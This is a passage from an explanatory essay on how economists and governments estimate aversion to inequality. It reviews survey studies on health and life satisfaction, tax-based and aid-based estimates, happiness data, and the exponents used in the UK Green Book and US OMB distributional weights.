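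People might reasonably give extra priority to those who are both poor and unhealthy. If they do, a weight from these surveys partly reflects concern about poverty, and an analyst who has already weighted people by income would count that concern twice. McNamara and colleagues' comparison can't show how much the labels matter, because the studies also differed in method. For example, all four studies in the review that used the benefit trade-off questionnaire named the groups by class or wealth.

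Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, tested different labels on the same people. They asked 337 UK adults to divide a budget among three imaginary individuals, some of whom got more healthy years than others from the same resources. If one person benefits twice as much per unit of resources as another, an evaluator with an ε of 1 divides the resources equally, and the first person ends up with twice the health of the second. An evaluator with an ε of 3.2 gives the second person 1.6 times the resources, and the first ends up with 1.24 times the health.

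The median ε was 3.2 when participants saw only the individuals' initials and 3.5 when they also saw incomes. Showing incomes also led participants to favour the poor slightly for being poor. When everyone's choices were pooled, the estimated additional weight was about 22 per cent larger for the poorest of the three individuals than for the richest. Income labels therefore made a fairly small difference in this experiment. The method seems to matter much more, since an ε of 3.2 gives a relative weight of only about 1.8 for 62 healthy years against 74.

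#### People who choose equality at any price

The large groups who always choose the more equal programme could be confused, but some of them seem to mean it. Field, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Why object to inequalities in health and wellbeing?*, discussed similar choices with 68 people in online groups and telephone interviews. Some preferred an equal distribution even when nobody was better off under it, and they explained this by appealing to fairness and social cohesion. Many found a health gap particularly objectionable if differences in money had caused it. (In the allocation experiment, telling participants that income had caused the differences made no difference on average.)

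Ali (2017), in *How robust are value judgements of inequality aversion*, found that the share of respondents expressing extreme inequality aversion was 11 to 21 percentage points lower online than in a discussion group. Describing a specific health programme instead of an abstract one also reduced this share. The median answer still implied substantial aversion.

### Rating steps on the life satisfaction scale

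Life satisfaction surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). If the answers measure wellbeing, aversion to inequality in them is close to what a prioritarian means by ε. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) estimates this aversion from an August 2025 survey of 2,068 UK adults.

They asked for the weights directly. Respondents learned that helping someone move from 2 to 3 was worth 100 units, and then used a dial running from 0 to 100 to rate each of the higher steps. The median ratings were:

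| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rating | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

The median respondent thus considered helping someone at 2 about twice as important as helping someone at 9. By these ratings, moving 1,000 people from 2 to 3 would do more good than moving 1,500 people from 8 to 9.

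To summarize the ratings in a single number, Layard and Oparina used the fact that the isoelastic weight at level x is proportional to x^(−ε). Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

ln(rating) = constant − ε × ln(starting level)

They fitted this line to everyone's seven free ratings, leaving out the step they had fixed at 100. A median regression, which minimizes the sum of the absolute errors, gave an ε of 0.48. An ordinary regression, which minimizes the squared errors and so tracks the mean, gave 0.62. The median estimate fits well, since at ε = 0.48 someone at 2 gets 2.06 times the weight of someone at 9, compared with 2.04 in the table.

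An ε of 0.48 also depends on treating 0 on the scale as zero wellbeing. If zero wellbeing were at 2, the same ratings would imply an ε of about 0.27, based on the medians for the steps from 3 upwards.

#### People who found the task unclear

About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all. Their estimated ε was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense. People who struggled tended to give every step the same rating, which an analyst can't distinguish from a considered belief that all steps matter equally.

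Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may be too low. This is probably right, and a median of 0.6 to 0.7 seems a better estimate for people who understood the task. But respondents with more education found the questions clearer, and they may also have different values. Someone who really thinks every step is equally important might also find it odd to be asked for seven separate ratings.

Satisfied people were less averse to inequality. The estimate was 0.14 for people who rated their lives at 10 and around 0.5 for most of those at 7 or below. This could be self-interest, or people at the bottom of the scale may know better what it is like to be there.

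### Choosing between gambles

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used choices instead of ratings and found much stronger aversion. They recruited 300 UK adults and described five lives that differed in work, relationships and fitness. Participants' median ratings of these lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

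Participants then took the role of a policymaker choosing between two policies. One would give everybody the same life, for example the one at 6. The other would raise some people to 8 and lower the rest to 4. The share of people who would lose started at half. Each time a participant refused the second policy, the share fell, first to one in five, then one in ten, one in a hundred and eventually one in a million. Someone who is indifferent between the policies when a share p of people lose gives the loss (1−p)/p times as much weight as the equal-sized gain.

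The median participant refused the unequal policy if one in five people would lose and accepted it if one in ten would. Cooper and colleagues estimated that this participant would be indifferent if about 14 per cent would lose, which means that a loss counted 6.1 times as much as a gain. When participants made similar choices about a medical risk to themselves, the median ratio was only 2.2. Of the participants, 87 per cent were averse to inequality in society, and 73 per cent were more averse to it than to risk in their own lives.

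These choices imply a willingness to give up a lot of average life satisfaction for equality. The UK average was 7.45, but by the median participant's choices, the actual distribution is only as good as one in which everybody has 5.69.

Aversion to inequality was not significantly correlated with political alignment (the correlation was −0.05). This is surprising, because political views strongly predicted Americans' answers about leaky transfers of income. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about life satisfaction don't remind people of familiar arguments over money. Their sample is large enough to rule out a strong link, but not a weak one.

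These answers are hard to summarize with a single ε because the median ratio was 6.1 whether the starting point was 4, 6 or 8. Under the isoelastic function, the ratio should fall as the starting point rises. At ε = 3, for example, it would be 5.4 at a starting point of 4 and 2.2 at 8. A constant ratio fits the Kolm-Pollak form, in which priority depends on absolute gaps, but it would also appear if participants had picked odds that felt safe and used them every time.

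### Why ratings and gambles disagree

The ratings and the gambles can't both describe the same person. Someone with Layard and Oparina's median ratings counts a fall from 6 to 4 as a loss of 152 units and a rise from 6 to 8 as a gain of 129. She should therefore accept a policy that moves up to 46 per cent of people from 6 to 4 and everyone else from 6 to 8. But Cooper and colleagues' median participant refused when 20 per cent would lose.

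Part of the explanation is that in the ratings a government only chooses whom to help, whereas in the gambles the policymaker harms some people to benefit others. Many people think it worse to cause a loss than to withhold a gain of the same size, and this would push up the answers to the gambles even if people gave no priority to the worse off. The same problem affected the protected-level test.

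The format of the answers matters too. To compare the bottom of the scale with the top, a researcher has to multiply the ratios from three separate gambles, so a ratio of 4 in each becomes 64. To express a ratio of 64 on Layard and Oparina's dial, a respondent would have had to set it below 2 out of 100. People tend to avoid the ends of such scales, and respondents who didn't understand the task pulled the ratings further towards equality.

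Self-interest and misjudged odds probably explain less. Cooper and colleagues told participants that the policy would affect them too, so fear for themselves could have raised their aversion to inequality, and aversion to personal risk was correlated with aversion to inequality. But this fear can't easily explain why most people were more cautious for society than for themselves. People also tend to overweight small probabilities. Correcting for this reduces the estimated aversion, but it is still several times stronger than the ratings imply.

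The pattern resembles the one for income, where choices between whole societies gave much higher values than leaky-bucket questions. The ratings are the closer match for a decision about whom to help with a limited budget. The gambles are more relevant if a policy would make some people's lives worse, but an analyst who uses them should say that the resulting value probably partly reflects an objection to causing harm.

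### Putting the results on one scale

The table converts each result to the weight on a gain for the worse-off group relative to the same gain for the better-off group. For Cooper and colleagues, the weight compares a move from 2 to 4 with a move from 8 to 10, as Layard and Oparina calculated from the study's gambles. The range reflects different ways of combining the participants' answers, and the lowest figure includes a correction for misjudged odds.

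| Survey | Levels compared | ε | Relative weight on the worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robson and colleagues, English questionnaire | 62 and 74 healthy years | 10.95 | 6.95 |
| Shimamoto and colleagues, US questionnaire | 58 and 72 healthy years | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Robson and colleagues, allocation experiment | 62 and 74 healthy years | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Layard and Oparina, median | Life satisfaction of 2 and 9 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
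| Layard and Oparina, mean | Life satisfaction of 2 and 9 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Cooper and colleagues | Moves from 2 to 4 and from 8 to 10 | about 1.8 to 3.5 | about 8 to 64 |

In terms of weights, the English health questionnaire implies three to four times as much priority for the worse off as the median life satisfaction ratings do. An ε of only 1.3 gives someone at 2 on the life satisfaction scale 6.95 times the weight of someone at 9. If an analyst used an ε of 10.95 on that scale, the person at 2 would count 14 million times as much as the person at 9. Using an ε of 0.48 for healthy years would give the poorest fifth too little weight, with a relative weight of 1.09.

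The weights range from 1.8 to 7.2 for health and from 2.1 to 64 for life satisfaction. The method used to elicit them explains more of this spread than whether people were asked about health or life satisfaction. There is no good evidence here that the public objects more to inequality in one than in the other.

The table also compares different kinds of groups. Few people rate their lives as low as 2, whereas 62 healthy years is an average for a fifth of the population. If we instead compare the least and most satisfied fifths of Layard and Oparina's sample, whose average ratings are about 2.6 and 8.7, the relative weight at ε = 0.48 is 1.8.

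With health, it is riskier to use an ε from group comparisons to weight individuals. Poor people may average 62 healthy years, but many live long, healthy lives and some die very young. At ε = 10.95, a person who will have only 31 healthy years gets almost 2,000 times the weight of a person who will have 62. Respondents who compared the poorest and richest fifths never agreed to such a large difference in weight. In the allocation experiment, where participants compared individuals, the median ε was 3.2, which gives the same person about nine times the weight.

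## Inferring the parameter from taxes, foreign aid and reported happiness

Surveys give very different values of ε depending on the question, and respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Governments' choices between richer and poorer people involve real money, so some economists look for the ε that is consistent with existing taxes and foreign aid. Del Campo and colleagues call this approach "revealed ethics" and apply the term to survey choices too. Other economists compare how happy people with different incomes say they are. Taxes mostly give values between 1 and 2, aid gives values below 1, and reported happiness gives about 1.3, but these numbers don't all measure the same thing.

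### Equal sacrifice

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that equality of taxation "means equality of sacrifice". The sacrifice is the wellbeing a taxpayer gives up, not the money. If a tax system imposes the same sacrifice on everyone, we can infer from its rates how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises.

Let Y be someone's income before tax and T the tax on it, and let the value of an income x be u(x) = x^(1−ε)/(1−ε). Equal sacrifice then means that

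u(Y) − u(Y − T) = the same amount for every taxpayer

If Y rises by one pound, both terms on the left have to rise equally. The first rises by Y^(−ε). The taxpayer keeps only 1 − m of the extra pound, where m is the marginal tax rate, so the second rises by (1 − m) × (Y − T)^(−ε). Setting the two equal and writing a for the average tax rate, T/Y, gives

1 − m = (1 − a)^ε

ε = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a)

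For someone with a marginal tax rate of 40 per cent and an average rate of 25 per cent, ε is ln 0.60 / ln 0.75, or about 1.8. At this value, a pound is worth 1.67 times as much at her after-tax income as at her pre-tax income, so keeping 60p of an extra pound is just enough to hold her sacrifice constant.

Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied the formula to earnings bands in nine tax years between 2000 and 2010. Weighting each band by its number of taxpayers, they estimated ε at 1.52. They also calculated ε for a single person on the average production wage in each year from 1948 to 2007, and these values averaged 1.45. An earlier study they cite, covering 20 rich countries, found values from 1 in Ireland to 1.79 in Austria.

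#### What the formula picks up

Real tax systems have a few fixed rates, and no single ε fits them exactly. Suppose the first £10,000 of income is tax-free and the rest is taxed at 20 per cent. Someone on £15,000 has an average rate of 6.7 per cent, which implies an ε of 3.2, while someone on £40,000 has an average rate of 15 per cent, which implies 1.4. The overall estimate therefore depends on how much weight each income level gets. When Groom and Maddison gave every earnings band equal weight, their estimate fell from 1.52 to 1.27, probably because this gave more influence to the few people with very high earnings, whose marginal and average rates are close together.

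The formula also gives a value above 1 for any tax whose average rate rises with income, however little the tax redistributes, because the marginal rate is then higher than the average rate. A tax with an average rate of 2 per cent and a marginal rate of 4 per cent gives an ε of 2.0, which is higher than the 1.8 for an average rate of 25 per cent and a marginal rate of 40 per cent. So an ε above 1 in an equal-sacrifice study mostly reflects the fact that income taxes are progressive.

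#### The conflict with the Pareto principle

Under the Pareto principle, a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Del Campo and colleagues, citing Berg and Piacquadio (2020), note that equal sacrifice is inconsistent with this principle.

The conflict can arise, for example, at ε = 1, where equal sacrifice means everyone loses the same percentage of their income. If two people earn 100 and 400, a 25 per cent tax leaves them with 75 and 300. Now suppose a cheaper way of collecting taxes would leave them with 76 and 310. Both people gain, but the first now gives up 24 per cent and the second 22.5 per cent. A government that insisted on equal sacrifice would have to reject the reform, even though it raises isoelastic social welfare at every value of ε.

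Using an equal-sacrifice estimate in a social welfare function is awkward, because the estimate depends on assuming that the government follows a rule that conflicts with maximizing the function. If an evaluator maximized the isoelastic sum and could redistribute money without losses, she would keep taxing the rich until everyone had the same income, for any positive ε.

#### Pooling taxes with other evidence

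Groom and Maddison's best-known figure, a central value of about 1.5 for the UK, comes from more than taxes. They combined the following estimates:

| Evidence | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax, 2000–2010 | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| Income tax, 1948–2007 (long-run level) | 1.57 | 0.48 |
| Household saving | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Demand for food | 3.57 | 2.19 |
| Demand for insurance | 2.19 | 0.24 |
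| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | 0.17 |

The pooled value is 1.53 assuming the estimates differ only by chance, and 1.59 assuming the true values also differ. The first calculation weights estimates by their precision, so the recent tax data get about 85 per cent of the weight. Dropping those data makes little difference, as the remaining estimates pool to 1.60.

Groom and Maddison couldn't reject the hypothesis that all the methods measure the same number, although the test came fairly close to rejecting it (p = 0.076). This is some evidence against the view that attitudes to risk, time and inequality differ, but it doesn't show that an evaluator ought to use one number for all three. Saving and insurance are decisions people make about their own lives. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report commissioned by the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) treat them as less direct evidence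 than tax schedules or explicitly social trade-offs.

### Finding the ε that makes a tax system optimal

Economists who study optimal taxation usually start with a value of ε and work out the best tax rates. Higher taxes fund more redistribution but discourage work, and an evaluator with a higher ε will accept a larger loss of output. The inverse-optimum method reverses this calculation by assuming that the existing tax system is the best one by the government's own standards and solving for the ε that would make this true.

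Suppose a government taxes a richer person's earnings at a rate t and gives the money to a poorer person. It considers raising t by enough to collect one more dollar if the richer person kept working as before. In fact she works a little less, which reduces the tax she pays on her existing earnings. If her earnings fall by e per cent when the share she keeps falls by 1 per cent, the part of the dollar that disappears is

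b = e × t / (1 − t)

Redistributive taxation is like a leaky bucket because some of the money is lost when higher taxes lead people to work less. If the current tax rate is optimal, raising it slightly must do as much harm as good, so the leaky-bucket formula gives ε.

At a tax rate of 50 per cent, b equals e. If the richer person has five times as much as the poorer one after tax, the implied ε is 0.14 when e is 0.2, 0.43 when e is 0.5, and 1 when e is 0.8. When e is above 1, raising the tax reduces revenue, so no value of ε could make the rate optimal.

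The tax system is the same in all these cases, and only the assumption about how work responds to tax has changed. The relevant value of e is the one the government believed when it set the tax. If ministers thought that e was 0.2 and an economist uses the true value of 0.8, she will mistake their error about work incentives for a strong aversion to inequality.

A full calculation needs more assumptions, including how earning ability varies across the population, how much revenue the government needs for other purposes, and how benefits affect poorer people's work. Nicholas Stern applied the method to income tax in 1977. Drawing on several kinds of evidence, he favoured a value of about 2, with a possible range from 1 to 10. He hoped to "prevent any reader taking such numbers away for direct use" in cost-benefit analysis.

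Bourguignon and Spadaro applied the method to the French tax and benefit system in 2012. Kot and Paradowski (2022) explain in *The Atlas of Inequality Aversion* that Bourguignon and Spadaro didn't force the weights to follow a single constant ε, but left out taxable income from sources other than work. The flexible weights are an advantage, since a real tax system might imply much more weight for the poor than for the middle class, but only slightly more for the middle class than for the rich.

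### Losses in foreign aid

Some of the aid that rich countries give poor ones never reaches the people it is meant for. If a donor gives anyway, an economist can treat the loss as the largest leak the donor will tolerate and use the leaky-bucket formula to infer ε. Del Campo and colleagues did this for several donors to education in Zambia. They convert an estimated loss of 89 per cent of the British money to an ε of 0.54, and an estimated loss of 94 per cent of the American money to an ε of 0.65.

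Someone can tolerate such large losses and still have an ε below 1 because the gap between the countries is so wide. The British figure implies that average consumption was roughly 60 times as high in the UK as in Zambia. At ε = 1, an evaluator would accept a loss of more than 98 per cent to move money from the UK to Zambia.

An earlier study by Richard Tol looked at all donors and recipients together, but tested a range of losses because nobody could observe the true figure. Del Campo and colleagues applied an average loss of 79 per cent to Tol's data and got parameter values from 0.39 for 2005 to 0.55 for 1965. Eleven of the 15 figures in that average come from one study of education in Zambia. Two figures for World Bank aid, from research on money diverted to offshore accounts, are only 8 and 15 per cent.

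A more basic problem is that the observed loss is only a lower bound on the loss a donor would tolerate. A donor that keeps giving when 89 per cent is lost might also tolerate a loss of 99 per cent, which would put its ε at about 1.1. The formula can also give a lower ε simply because aid is administered more honestly. If only 8 per cent of the British money had gone missing, the implied ε would be 0.02, even though British voters would have been just as generous.

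Aid data provide only a minimum for ε, not an estimate, unless we assume that donors limit their aid because the losses from giving more would be too high. They may instead limit it because they care more about their own citizens. An estimate of ε below 1 could then come from a government that is very averse to inequality at home but gives little weight to foreigners. The isoelastic function cannot represent this preference because it ignores who occupies each position.

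### What 24 studies found

Del Campo and colleagues searched two databases of academic papers, found 830 candidates and ended up with 24 studies that inferred ε from actual or hypothetical choices about distribution. They left out studies based only on consumer demand, saving or attitudes to risk. The 24 studies contained 435 estimates.

Estimates based on a whole country's taxes or income distribution are mostly between 1 and 2. Estimates are usually below 1 when an identified person, group or country pays for a transfer, as in foreign aid and the leaky-bucket surveys. Very few estimates are above 3. Whether the choices were real or hypothetical made no visible difference.

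Del Campo and colleagues suggest that people dislike imposing losses on someone they can identify. A new tax system also creates losers, but people don't have to think about who they are. The researchers add that people may see redistribution at home as part of a social contract and aid as charity. The survey by Giles Atkinson and colleagues fits the first explanation better, since it asked about the worldwide distribution of income without saying who would pay, and found parameter values between 2 and 3.

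The equal-sacrifice formula explains part of the split. It produces many of the estimates above 1, and it can't give a value below 1 for a progressive tax. The 435 estimates are also far from independent, because one study may report dozens of them for different years or income groups. Almost all of them concern rich countries. The range of 1 to 2 therefore accurately describes what these methods produce, but the number of estimates in it is weak evidence that the range is right.

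In the working-paper version, Del Campo and colleagues also checked whether ε varied with national income, inequality or time. The estimates fell gradually from about 2 in the 1970s to about 1.5 in the 2000s, but estimates within any one period differed from each other by much more than this.

### Estimates for 55 countries

Kot and Paradowski set out to build the "worldwide atlas" of inequality aversion that the economist Ragnar Frisch had called for in 1959. They produced 388 estimates for 55 countries between 1967 and 2018, using household incomes after taxes and benefits. The lowest is 0.97, for Peru in 2004, and the highest is 3.8, for Egypt in 1999. Ninety percent are below 2.5. In the most recent data, most European countries are near the top, along with Taiwan, Vietnam, Egypt and Uruguay. Richer countries don't have systematically higher values, and the averages for North America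 and sub-Saharan Africa don't differ statistically.

Their method works as follows.

1. They fit a smooth curve, called a generalized beta distribution, to a country's incomes. Two of its parameters, which they call a and p, together determine how quickly the number of people thins out towards an income of zero.
2. They calculate average social welfare under this curve. It is finite only if ε is below ap + 1. Above that limit, the weight on people with almost nothing grows so fast that the average becomes infinitely negative.
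3. They argue that a government wouldn't use an ε that makes social welfare infinite, so the country's ε must lie between 0 and ap + 1.
4. Since they know nothing about where in this range it lies, they take the midpoint, (ap + 1)/2.

Egypt's estimate of 3.8 is therefore only the midpoint of a range whose upper limit is 7.6. The midpoint is used because we don't know where in the range the value lies, not because Egyptians or their government ever made a choice that reveals it. The upper limit depends on how rare very low incomes are, so a country with few extremely poor people gets a high ε even if redistribution isn't the reason it has so few.

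The infinity also comes from the smooth curve. Real populations are finite, so social welfare is finite at any ε if everyone has some income. Kot and Paradowski justify the approach by arguing that voters in democracies choose the distribution they want, but their highest value comes from Egypt in 1999, which wasn't a democracy. Their atlas usefully describes how incomes are distributed, but it is very weak evidence of how much people in any country care about inequality.

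### Why copy existing policy?

Even a perfect estimate of the ε behind a tax system would describe only what a government does. Its taxes might be unjust. They might reflect lobbying by rich people, or a bargain in which no party got the system it wanted. Del Campo and colleagues admit that treating existing policies as good ones is a "heroic assumption", and that if the policies are bad, inferring ε from them perpetuates the mistake. They also say the estimates ultimately reflect the balance of power within a country.

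They offer two replies. One is that policies aren't necessarily bad, and democratically made policies may reflect what the public wants. Groom and Maddison cite a similar argument from Cowell and Gardiner, who point out that governments have to defend their taxes to voters. This is a weak reason to take the estimates seriously as evidence of public opinion, because voters choose between whole parties and few know what an average tax rate is.

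The other reply is that a government should be consistent. If it uses one ε in its tax system, it has some reason to use the same ε in climate policy. But it could also become consistent by changing its taxes. Consistency also doesn't help in judging the tax system itself, because an evaluator who uses the ε from the current income tax to assess a reform of that tax has assumed that the current tax is right.

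The estimates also conflict. If one person consumes 60 times as much as another, the aid-based value of 0.54 gives the poorer person 9 times the richer person's weight, while a tax-based value of 1.5 gives her 465 times the weight. Del Campo and colleagues think it unlikely that countries would accept the higher value in international policy. They also find it "highly dubious" to care less about inequality across borders than within them, because this contradicts the principle that all people count equally. That objection should be decisive for an impartial evaluator. The low aid-based values may help predict what rich countries will agree to, but they are poor evidence about what ε should be.

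### Reported happiness

Happiness surveys avoid this objection because they don't depend on what governments do. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) used six large surveys, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, in which people reported their household income and how happy or satisfied they were.

To measure how quickly extra income loses its effect, Layard and colleagues assumed that

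reported happiness = constant × (y^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) + effects of other circumstances + error

where y is household income. The other circumstances included age, sex, education, marriage and employment. They tried values of η from 0 to 3 and looked for the one that fitted the answers best. The six surveys gave strikingly similar results, from 1.19 to 1.34, and the best single value was 1.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.37. Men and women, younger and older people, and people with more and less education also had similar values.

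At η = 1.26, an extra dollar does 5.7 times as much for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $40,000. Across the confidence interval, this multiple ranges from about 5 to 6.7.

These results depend on how people use the happiness scale. If a step from 8 to 9 represents a bigger improvement than a step from 4 to 5, the scale will understate the extra happiness of richer people, and the estimate of η will be too high. Layard and colleagues found signs of this in a German survey that questioned the same people every year. After allowing for changes in people's circumstances, they found that happier people's answers varied less from year to year than less happy people's, which suggests that steps near the top of the scale represent larger differences in happiness. Correcting for this lowered the combined estimate only slightly, to 1.24. The correction assumes that unexplained changes in people's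 true happiness are equally large at every level of happiness.

Layard and colleagues also allowed for different average levels of happiness in each country and year, because a Dane and a Pole might use the scale differently. The estimate therefore rests on comparisons between people in the same country. Applying it to a dollar moved from Denmark to Zambia also requires assuming that the same curve holds in both countries.

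The figure of 1.26 is an estimate of η, which describes how much good money does for people, not how much priority the worse off should have. Layard and colleagues say in a footnote that anyone who also gives extra weight to people with low wellbeing needs to make a further adjustment.

The happiness data therefore give a prioritarian only part of the calculation. If she sets the zero of wellbeing at an income of $1,000 and uses an ε of 1 for wellbeing, the person on $40,000 has about 1.37 times the wellbeing of the person on $10,000. The weight on the poorer person's dollar then rises from 5.7 to about 7.9. She cannot use happiness surveys to judge whether that increase is too large or too small.

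## The values governments and statistical agencies use

Governments that weight costs and benefits by income have mostly chosen values between 1 and 1.4. The British and American governments presented theirs as estimates of η, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. This makes the choice look technical. Agencies that publish Atkinson indices tend to use lower values, some as low as 0.25.

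### Britain's two values

The Green Book is the UK Treasury's manual for judging whether public projects are worth their cost, and government departments have to follow it when they propose significant spending. The February 2026 edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), gives this formula for weighting a group's gains and losses:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

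A gain of £100 counts as £246 if it goes to people on half the median income, and as £41 if it goes to people on twice the median. Incomes are adjusted for household size and make-up.

According to HM Treasury, the 1.3 is an estimate of η, the elasticity of marginal utility, from a review of international evidence. If we take this description literally, the formula only adjusts for the fact that an extra pound benefits a poor person more than a rich one, as a utilitarian would. It gives no further priority to the worse off, so a prioritarian would have to add a second weight for wellbeing.

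Analysts don't have to weight every project. The manual asks for an estimate of the effects on different groups' welfare if redistribution is one of the project's aims or if the distributional effects are highly significant, and analysts must show any weighted figures next to unweighted ones. If the group's median income is uncertain, the manual also suggests testing how the result changes with different values. It doesn't suggest this test for the exponent, which is at least as uncertain.

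Using a group's median income also hides inequality within the group. Suppose everyone in one town has the national median income, while in another town a third of people have half the median, a third have the median and a third have twice the median. The formula gives both towns a weight of 1. Weighting each person separately would give the second town an average weight of 1.29, because the poor third's weight is further above 1 than the rich third's is below it. An equal payment to everyone in the second town is therefore worth more than the formula implies.

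The Green Book used a different value to compare people at different dates. Until October 2026, its discount rate was

pure time preference + η × growth in consumption + allowance for catastrophic risk = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

The middle term is included because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will benefit them less. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years. On these grounds alone, an extra pound for them was worth 50p under the discount rate, whereas an extra pound for someone twice as rich today was worth 41p under the distributional weights. Both exponents were supposed to be the elasticity of marginal utility, so it is odd for one manual to give them different values if that elasticity is a fact about how much money benefits people.

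The Treasury used neither value for future health. It discounted health gains at 1.5 per cent, leaving out the term for income growth on the grounds that a healthy year doesn't become less valuable as people get richer.

### The 2026 review

The Treasury appointed Freeman and Groom in December 2025 to review the discount rate, and they reported on 30 June 2026. They judged values from 1 to 1.5 plausible for both exponents and recommended 1.25 for each.

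They gave the most weight to evidence about public choices, such as tax schedules, and to reported wellbeing and informed opinion. They used people's private saving and insurance decisions mainly as a check. Most of the British estimates they reviewed were ones Groom had already pooled with Maddison. The pooled estimate was 1.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.44 to 1.61.

This interval excludes 1.25 as well as 1. Freeman and Groom say they chose a value below 1.5 because several of the pooled estimates describe private behaviour, and because pooling them assumes that people have the same attitude to risk, time and inequality. But these reasons give little support for a lower value. Leaving out insurance only lowers the pooled estimate to about 1.51, and taxes, which they consider among the most direct evidence, give at least 1.5 by themselves. The case for a lower value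 has to rest on the life satisfaction estimate of 1.32 and on expert opinion.

The experts disagree. In a 2018 survey of economists by Drupp and colleagues, the mean recommendation was about 1.35 and the median was 1. In Freeman and Groom's own survey for the review, the median was 1 for all respondents and 1.4 for the expert subgroup. Some respondents wanted 1.5, one thought 0.8 was more accurate, and another wanted to leave it at 1 because it was "a rather arbitrary number" and changing it would make the discounting formula harder to use.

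The figure of 1.25 matches the median choice of philosophers in a 2023 survey by Nesje and colleagues. They were choosing it for a climate model, together with a pure time preference of 0.075 per cent, far below the 0.5 per cent in the Green Book. They were considering how much the present generation owes to later ones, so their answer is reasonable evidence for a discount rate, though less so when used without their time preference. It is weak evidence for how to weight rich and poor people alive today.

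Freeman and Groom also check their recommendation against the leaky bucket. For a small transfer from one person to another who has half as much, the largest acceptable loss is 50 per cent at an exponent of 1, 58 per cent at 1.25 and 65 per cent at 1.5. They call their value "a deliberate social calibration" and don't claim that any single method produces it. This is more candid than presenting 1.3 as an estimate, and it lets anyone who finds 58 per cent too high or too low object.

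#### Why use one number for both?

Freeman and Groom accept that inequality between people differs from inequality over time. They still recommend using the same exponent for both, because using two would complicate appraisals and create an unexplained difference between how the government treats people at different dates and how it treats people at the same date. They call this a "simplifying public convention" and say explicitly that it is not a finding that the two exponents are equal.

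The convention makes little difference in this case. Lowering the exponent for distributional weights from 1.3 to 1.25 reduces the weight at half the median income from 2.46 to 2.38. For a region where the median income is 10 per cent below the national figure, the weight is 1.14 at the recommended value and varies from 1.11 to 1.17 over the plausible range. A government cannot direct much more investment to poorer regions by adjusting the exponent.

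The effect on discounting is also modest. The review's formula for a discount rate without project risk is

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

This calculation uses a lower growth forecast of 1.5 per cent, and its last term allows for rare economic disasters. Exponents of 1 and 1.5 would give rates of 1.5 and 2.25 per cent, respectively. Freeman and Groom then compared the result with government bond yields, survey answers and other countries' guidance, and settled on 2 per cent. They added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project.

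The review also recommends that analysts stop testing how results change with the discount rate, on the grounds that a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the review. If any value from 1 to 1.5 is plausible and 1.25 is partly a convention, a decision maker has good reason to ask whether a project still looks worthwhile at 1.5. For distributional weights, the review does keep a limited comparison. It recommends that analysts report an unweighted total and, where distribution matters, a total weighted at 1.25.

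#### The Treasury's response

The Treasury published its response on 28 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and cut the headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent (University of York, 2026). Freeman and Groom proposed the new rate, but adopting it doesn't by itself commit the Treasury to an exponent of 1.25, because the bond yields alone could support a rate of 3 per cent.

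### The American value of 1.4

In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation and spending from within the White House, revised two sets of instructions to government agencies. Circular A-4 covers regulations and Circular A-94 covers spending programmes. Both allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, and gave the formula in a footnote:

weight = (group's median income / US median income)^(−1.4)

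This is the Green Book's formula with a slightly higher exponent. The weight is 2.64 at half the median income and 0.38 at twice the median, so a dollar counts about seven times as much for the poorer group as for the richer one. Like the Treasury, the office presented its exponent as the elasticity of marginal utility. The exponent is between the 1.26 that Layard and colleagues estimated from reported happiness and the average of 1.61 in Acland and Greenberg's analysis of earlier studies.

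The weights can turn a policy's net cost into a net benefit. Suppose a regulation costs households on twice the median income $100 million and benefits households on half the median by $40 million. Without weights, the regulation has a net cost of $60 million. The weights reduce the cost to $38 million and raise the benefit to $106 million, which gives a net benefit of $68 million.

#### The case against the weights

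Critics objected that the footnote changed the purpose of benefit-cost analysis, which traditionally tests whether a policy's gains to some people exceed its losses to others, measured in money. The regulation in the example fails this test, but an agency could approve it under the new formula. A small transfer between these two groups would also pass under the formula, even if up to 86 per cent of it were lost.

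Many economists also think that governments should leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. If more than 40 per cent of the money taxed from richer households reaches poorer ones, a transfer could leave both groups better off than the regulation would. For instance, if the government taxed the rich $90 million and half of it was lost, the poor would receive $45 million, which is $5 million more than under the regulation, and the rich would pay $10 million less.

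This is a good argument if the transfer is available. An agency that writes rules about air pollution or workplace safety can't change income tax, and Congress may not intend to. In that case, if the agency rejects the regulation, the poorer households get neither its benefits nor a transfer.

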